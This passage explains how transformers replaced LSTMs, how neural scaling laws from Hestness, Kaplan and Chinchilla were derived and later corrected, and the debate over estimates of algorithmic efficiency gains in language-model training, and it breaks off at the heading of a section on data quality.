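An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each token it computes three sets of values between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate sets how much of each number in memory to keep, the input gate sets how much new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on:

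**new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information**

If the forget gate stays near 1, a number can stay in memory for many tokens, so the network can keep a record that the subject of a sentence is plural until it reaches the verb. But the memory has a fixed size and has to hold everything useful from the earlier text. The network also can't process the hundredth token until it has processed the ninety-ninth, because each step needs the previous step's result.

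Since 2014 some translation systems had added attention, which lets a network draw directly on the most relevant earlier words, to networks of this kind. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the step-by-step memory. A transformer layer works as follows:

1. Multiply the numbers representing each token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value (each a list of numbers).
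2. Score each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Divide by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep the scores from growing too large.
3. Convert each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. Average the values of all the tokens using these weights.

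The whole calculation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and softmax is the conversion in step 3. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, then passes each token's result through a small ordinary network. The averages don't depend on word order, so the transformer also adds numbers that encode each token's position.

In a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a single pass through a 1,000-token text trains the model on 1,000 predictions. An LSTM layer needs 1,000 consecutive steps for this pass, while a transformer layer needs a small, fixed number. The transformer also does its arithmetic as a few large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors far better than many small ones, as Raina and colleagues found in 2009. It does not always do less arithmetic, since doubling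 the length of the text quadruples the number of token pairs to score. These advantages apply mainly to training, because a transformer still generates its output one token at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues compared their system with published results on English-to-German translation. An ensemble averages several networks.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
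| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble (convolutional) | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The small transformer beat the best earlier ensemble with about one twenty-third of the compute, but it did worse than the earlier systems on English-to-French, where only the large transformer set a record. Nobody re-tuned the older systems, so the comparison could have overstated the transformer's advantage, but later tests confirmed that transformers need less compute than LSTMs.

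Besides being faster, transformers made better use of long passages than LSTMs did. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use.

### Hestness and colleagues find power laws

Banko and Brill, and later Sun and colleagues, had found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the relationship more systematically in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. They trained networks on portions of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each.

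Error followed a power law, error = a × m^(−b), where m is the number of training examples and a and b are constants. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with steepness b. The last two columns below follow from the values of b.

| Task and measure of error | b | Reduction from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (loss) | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000× |
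| Translation (wrong tokens) | 0.128 | 8% | 220× |
| Speech (wrong characters) | 0.299 | 19% | 10× |
| ImageNet (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 19% | 9× |

The figure of 39,000 is an illustration, because no model can eliminate all of the loss on text. Power laws also fail on very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues thought Banko and Brill's results looked like a power law too. Over a limited range, a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell apart from a logarithmic curve.

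Better designs and training methods lowered the line without making it steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words. For predicting characters, Adam, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, lowered the loss by about 5%, which by the power law is worth about 1.7 times as much data. (The models trained with Adam also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters, so the saving in data was not a saving in compute.)

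If designs never change the exponent, a better design has the same advantage at every scale, so researchers can use small datasets to choose between designs. Hestness and colleagues suggested doing this, but they had not tested transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

### Kaplan and colleagues recommend larger models

At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues measured how a transformer's loss depends on model size, data and training compute. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each formula below applies when only the listed input is scarce.

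| Scarce input | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Training compute, C (in FLOP) | (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, while keeping the number of parameters the same, changed the loss by only a few percent.

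These formulas let a developer plan a training run. As with the digit-reading network of 1998, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each example, and here each token is an example, so training compute is

**C ≈ 6ND**

With a fixed compute budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. According to their results, a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop training well before the loss levels off.

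Most developers followed this advice. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, Gopher (2021) had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas could not hold at every scale. At around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. That threshold was about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 later that year.

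### Chinchilla corrects the balance

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at the AI company DeepMind. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which one had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
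- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each. Small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones because the budget paid for too few tokens, so the best size lay in between.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about three times as large on about three times as many tokens. In a direct test at 10^21 FLOP, a model of about 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen.

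Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment, which normally shrinks towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned all their runs for the same length. Partway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than at the end of a shorter run planned to stop at that point, and this made short training look less useful than it was.

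But Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that this mattered little. The main problem was that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, and had studied small models, in which these can be half of the total. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the best size grew as C^0.49 with the embeddings counted and as C^0.74 without them. Changing only the count reproduced both earlier results, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

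The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

**E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink.

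To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as many tokens. The formula predicts the following losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss that always remains, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
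| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Limited data added almost five times as much to Gopher's predicted loss as limited size did. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.03 to the loss, but its extra data removed 0.09. Chinchilla used about 17% more compute by the 6ND rule, but training Gopher on 17% more tokens would have lowered its predicted loss by only 0.01.

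Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. Chinchilla also used an improved version of the Adam optimizer and a slightly different mix of training text, so the new balance between model size and training data may not explain all of the improvement.

The change was algorithmic progress in the narrow sense, because it came mostly from better training settings. According to the formula, a model of Gopher's size would need about 750 billion tokens and 2.1 times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla.

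### A correction to the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not reproduce the fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their data, so the Epoch AI team recovered 240 usable results from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart. The corrected formula is

**L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366**

The original fitting program stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting, and Hoffmann and colleagues then rounded the constants too much. They also reported an uncertainty so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

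The correction makes the formula agree with the other two methods. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation.

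Predictions for particular models change more. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is about half the original gap. A model of Gopher's size would need 1.5 times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss, instead of 2.1 times. The correction makes a larger difference if a developer keeps the training data at 300 billion tokens and only enlarges the model. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model would not quite match Chinchilla, but with the corrected ones, a model with 2.2 trillion parameters would, using nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

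At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so the best model size for a budget of C is √(C/120). For GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, that is about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times as large and was trained on less than a third as much data.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but this ratio ignores inference compute, which is lower for smaller models. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train small models on many more tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

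### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes GPT-3 as functionally similar to GPT-2, with over 100 times as many parameters and 14 times as much training text. OpenAI did not disclose the size or training data of GPT-4.

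| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Undisclosed |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB | Undisclosed |
| Training compute (FLOP) | Roughly 2 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | 55 | 81.5 | – |
| Natural Questions, general knowledge | 4% | 14.6% | – |
| MMLU | – | 43.9% | 86.4% |

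The table's compute figure for GPT-2 is a guess based on 20 passes through its training text. That text would come to about 9.5 billion tokens, so one pass would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Assuming 20 passes, training compute grew more than 150-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It then grew 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The compute figure for GPT-3 comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

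GPT-3 also made it practical to use a language model for a new task without training it further. Developers had usually adapted a model to each task by training it on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a description of the task and typically 10 to 100 solved examples in GPT-3's prompt, leaving its parameters unchanged. Adding examples raised its CoQA score from 81.5 to 85.0, and 64 examples raised its Natural Questions score from 14.6% to 29.9%. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, but it struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

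Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and so, often, did the benefit of solved examples. Comparing these models gives better evidence for the effect of scale than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4, because OpenAI may have changed the design, data and post-training between those two.

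MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla's score of 67.6%, published in March 2022, was higher than both predictions.

### Why loss did not reveal which abilities would appear

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, by fitting a power law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. But the predicted loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned of this, comparing improvement in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which technologies will drive it.

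One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model improves from assigning the right answer a probability of 10% to assigning it 100%. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.00023. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting values. A model could therefore learn arithmetic without any visible change in its average loss.

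Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. If a calculation has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. So steady progress on each step can look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong choices. If the probability of the right choice rises from 20% to 30% while that of one wrong choice rises from 10% to 35%, the model will pick a wrong choice despite giving the right one more probability. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong choices will change.

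### What the scaling laws leave out

Each scaling law describes one design trained on one kind of data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla results come from a single type of transformer, one way of dividing text into tokens, one text collection and a single pass through the data. The constants are therefore of little use for predicting what happens when developers run out of new text and have to repeat it. Researchers also cannot directly compare losses between models that divide text into tokens differently.

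The advice to grow models and data together is more general than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance on another collection of web text and on computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also had little evidence at large scale, with only two comparable runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. In their smaller runs, the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute, so even their formula may recommend models that are too large.

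The formula can miss large differences between models. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for Gopher, which was trained on the same number of tokens with less than twice the compute. But Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Some of this gap may be due to the loose connection between loss and test scores, but the models also differed in their training text and design details, which the formula treats as fixed.

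## How fast language-model training became more efficient, and the dispute over the estimate

The Chinchilla formula has no term for the date, so it cannot show how much model designs and training methods improved over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added the date to the formula and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012. The estimate quickly became a standard figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, cites a 2024 study for efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year. Other researchers have since questioned whether the rate is right and whether it measures new inventions at all.

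### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They used three collections of text (Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103) on which researchers had measured perplexity for years. They also required each model's date, size and amount of training data, which left 231 models. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the results.

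Their formula multiplies the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, by factors that grow with time:

**L = A / (N × e^(a × t))^α + B / (D × e^(b × t))^β**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which methods got better at using parameters and data. If b were 0.5, a year of progress would have the same effect as using about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as much data. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and the required compute halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The formula leaves out E, the loss that always remains, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. It also does not separate better training text from better use of the same text, so its measure of software progress in pretraining includes both.

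The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula. They fitted each version to all the models except one, used it to predict the result for the model left out, and repeated this for every model.

| Estimate | Halving time | Interval | Yearly gain at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ten best formulas together | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 1.6× to 256× |
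| Conference version | About 8 months | 2–22 months (90%) | 1.5× to 64× |

People usually quote the first interval, rounded to 5 to 14 months. The interval in Ho and colleagues' conference abstract is much wider, although a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one from the same analysis. Epoch AI later reported a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which it said came from updated data. Even the narrower interval allows a total gain over nine years of anywhere from about 190-fold to 17-million-fold.

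### The 22,000-fold total

The study's most quoted number is a total gain of 22,000-fold, which Ho and colleagues got by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. At one halving every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.6 years, roughly the length of that period.

Gundlach and colleagues assign the same total to 2012–2023, but 11 years at that rate would give about 90,000. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) extended the same rate over 12 years and got about 262,000, more than ten times Gundlach and colleagues' total.

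Nobody has observed a gain this large directly. Every gain Ho and colleagues found between models in their data was less than 10,000-fold, and they called their total a naive extrapolation. They warned that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in models much smaller than today's. Their trend is therefore poor evidence that a tiny model trained with every modern method could match a huge one.

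Training compute grew even faster, by a factor of about a million over the same period. To estimate how much this improved performance, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another into shares, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for ImageNet. The shares below follow from their results.

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
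| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 56% | 31% | 13% |

Across all the pairs of models that Ho and colleagues examined, larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for the rest. The share due to methods fell over time, mainly because developers increased compute so quickly. Ho and colleagues also tested whether efficiency gains had slowed after various dates and found no sign of a slowdown.

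### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe and points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after learning how good their methods are.

If well-funded labs have both more data and better methods, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, because it includes the data but not the quality of the methods. It then attributes too little improvement to the passing of time, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if a lab with better methods can beat its rivals with a modest training run and so has no reason to pay for a larger one.

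Whitfill tested the argument on simulated models, using the real dates and dataset sizes. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The formula estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much the simulated labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill offers only one piece of evidence about the direction of the error, and it suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated progress. Experiments with fixed methods had put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the effect of time by the effect of data, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. With the larger exponent, required compute would halve about every six years, and the total improvement would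 be about threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and it is probably much too large. The exponent of 0.37 comes from a formula that includes E, so it applies only to the loss above E. A formula without E needs a smaller exponent to fit the same losses. Kaplan and colleagues also left out E and, with methods held fixed, found an exponent of 0.095 for data. That more comparable figure gives a discrepancy of a little over twofold. Leaving out E should also shrink the measured effects of time and data by similar proportions, which would leave their ratio about the same. Ho and colleagues did find that including E made little difference to the halving time.

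Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, a pattern that would make Ho and colleagues' estimate too high, but the tendency was not statistically significant.

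### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
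|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each unit | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Older schedule | Under 1.05× |

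Even these modest gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Testing each component separately had suggested that this model would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suspect that the parts of each design work best together, so putting a single old part into a modern model does more harm than replacing the whole set.

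The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by rough estimates from other papers for three things they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product is about 76, and the 22,000 is around 290 times as large.

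### An advantage that grows with compute

The gap could close if some innovations help more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 20 to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a power law to the best results:

**loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−x)**

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that always remains.

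| Design | Exponent, x | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

These small differences compound as compute grows. An LSTM needs about 24 times the compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) to match the reduction that a modern transformer gets from ten times the compute. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the advantage at about 77-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* had estimated 20- to 50-fold from published translation results.

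The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components that Gundlach and colleagues replaced in the retro version give a nearly constant gain. Hestness and colleagues had found the same for most better designs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports that improvements to the exponent are rarer than constant gains, with transformers and mixture-of-experts models as exceptions.

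Ho and colleagues had also estimated the transformer's gain, at only 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage, so the gain is nearly the same at every scale. If the true advantage grew with compute, much of that growth could be counted in the yearly trend and mistaken for new inventions, as in the ImageNet formula. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with exponents that changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as their preferred version. The records of past models were therefore not detailed enough to rule out either explanation.

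### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. (GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much.) They also calculated how much developers gained at that scale by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain on a log scale |
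|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of the gain. The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930. That figure still appears in the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues and in the forecasting paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

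A 3,360-fold gain over 2012–2023 is about 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they have accounted for all but a factor of 6.5 of the estimated progress, based on comparing 3,360 with a total of 22,000, which covers only 2014–2023. If Ho and colleagues' rate held from 2012, the unexplained factor is about 28. Better data, better tokenization and many small innovations could account for some of the gap, but so could an error in either study.

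The gain from rebalancing is probably somewhat too high, because Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 2.4 instead of 3.7, which would lower the total to about 2,100. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice exactly, but for many models nobody outside the company knows how it chose the model's size.

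The extrapolation from LSTMs to transformers matters far more. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curve by a factor of about 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total would range from 485 to 35,860 if the curves still matched the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if only the exponents changed. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so this conclusion is much firmer than the total.

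The LSTM's exponent is also hard to estimate precisely. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and much less time on LSTMs, and the re-tests by Melis and colleagues showed how much careful tuning can improve an LSTM, so the comparison could understate how well LSTMs scale. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which could have caused the opposite error, since transformers do best when they have a lot of earlier text to use.

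A modernised LSTM called xLSTM does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At equal compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss across the whole range. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and they used a transformer design from 2023, so others need to check the result. It suggests that the older LSTM's poor scaling comes from the details of its design rather than from processing text with a step-by-step memory. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who deliberately used the kind of LSTM that researchers had in 2012.

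### Progress depends on the reference

When a newer method's advantage over older ones grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on which older method we compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms every year but more and more compute. Their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their gain over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2, so its growth rate is zero.

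Both measurements are correct. The first shows how much compute an LSTM would need to keep up with newer models, and the second shows whether developers have found anything better than the transformer. A forecaster who wants to know how fast algorithms would improve without more compute needs the second, because even a reliable trend measured against LSTMs would not guarantee any improvement over current models.

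The example shows zero growth only because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this advantage also grows with compute. One found a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20, so the studies disagree widely on its size. If the advantage does grow, the series would show progress against ordinary transformers too, and scale-dependent changes would account for more than 88% of the gain.

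Scale dependence also means that developers with little compute saw much slower progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, while Moore's law would improve hardware 32-fold in ten years. The scale-independent part of their 2023 total is only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show what this could mean if compute stopped growing. Economists usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme scale-dependent case, capability equals min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T, and with fixed compute, capability cannot exceed T². The real world is presumably somewhere in between.

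More compute can also make better algorithms easier to find. Forethought argues that by 2026, even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly have missed it. At small scale, a new design with a slight advantage can easily lose to an old one that researchers have spent years tuning.

### Byrnes, Amodei and Ho's reply

Steven Byrnes, who admits having no experience of training language models, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better designs and training rules have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. This guess combines a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for tricks they left out. It excludes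 better data, methods for handling long texts, and post-training, all of which Byrnes considers important.

One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations, and listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models. The reader credited one, an optimizer called Muon, with roughly doubling efficiency. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the listed innovations came after 2023 and were outside the study's scope. That answers the criticism of the study, but the objection still applies to Byrnes's estimate, which runs to 2026.

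Byrnes checked the estimate against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. Byrnes chose all of these factors except the first so that they would multiply to 600, so the breakdown shows only that the estimate is possible.

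Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed at a much higher rate, about 4 times a year, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He recalled a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year, which is equivalent to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, and guessed that the rate had risen since. He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10.

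Byrnes finds Amodei's estimate of 4 times a year implausible, because seven years at that rate would be about a 16,000-fold improvement. But Amodei gave 4 as the current rate, and earlier rates could have been much lower. Byrnes also suspects double counting, since Amodei includes ways of running models more efficiently on the hardware, and some of those gains only prevent larger groups of chips from sitting idle. Amodei knows far more than outsiders about what companies have found, but he gave no data or method, so the figure is hard to check.

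Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, replied to the criticisms in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho agreed that the assumption of equally good methods at every lab was clearly false, and called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." Ho also found scale dependence plausible, but did not want to rely too much on one study with small experiments and a very long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, another study led by Ho, tried to measure progress directly from released models, but had too few suitable models to test for scale dependence.

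Ho still estimated that software progress made training several times as efficient each year, because different methods had given rates of about that size. At the essay's best guess of 10 times a year, training would have become a million times as efficient over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. Ho doubted that new algorithms alone could explain such a large gain, since the two models' designs are not very different, and thought that scale dependence and better data both played important roles.

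Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so scale dependence cannot explain everything. An advantage that grows only with compute would have stayed about the same, whereas better training data could have kept raising performance.

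## How much of the efficiency gain came from better data

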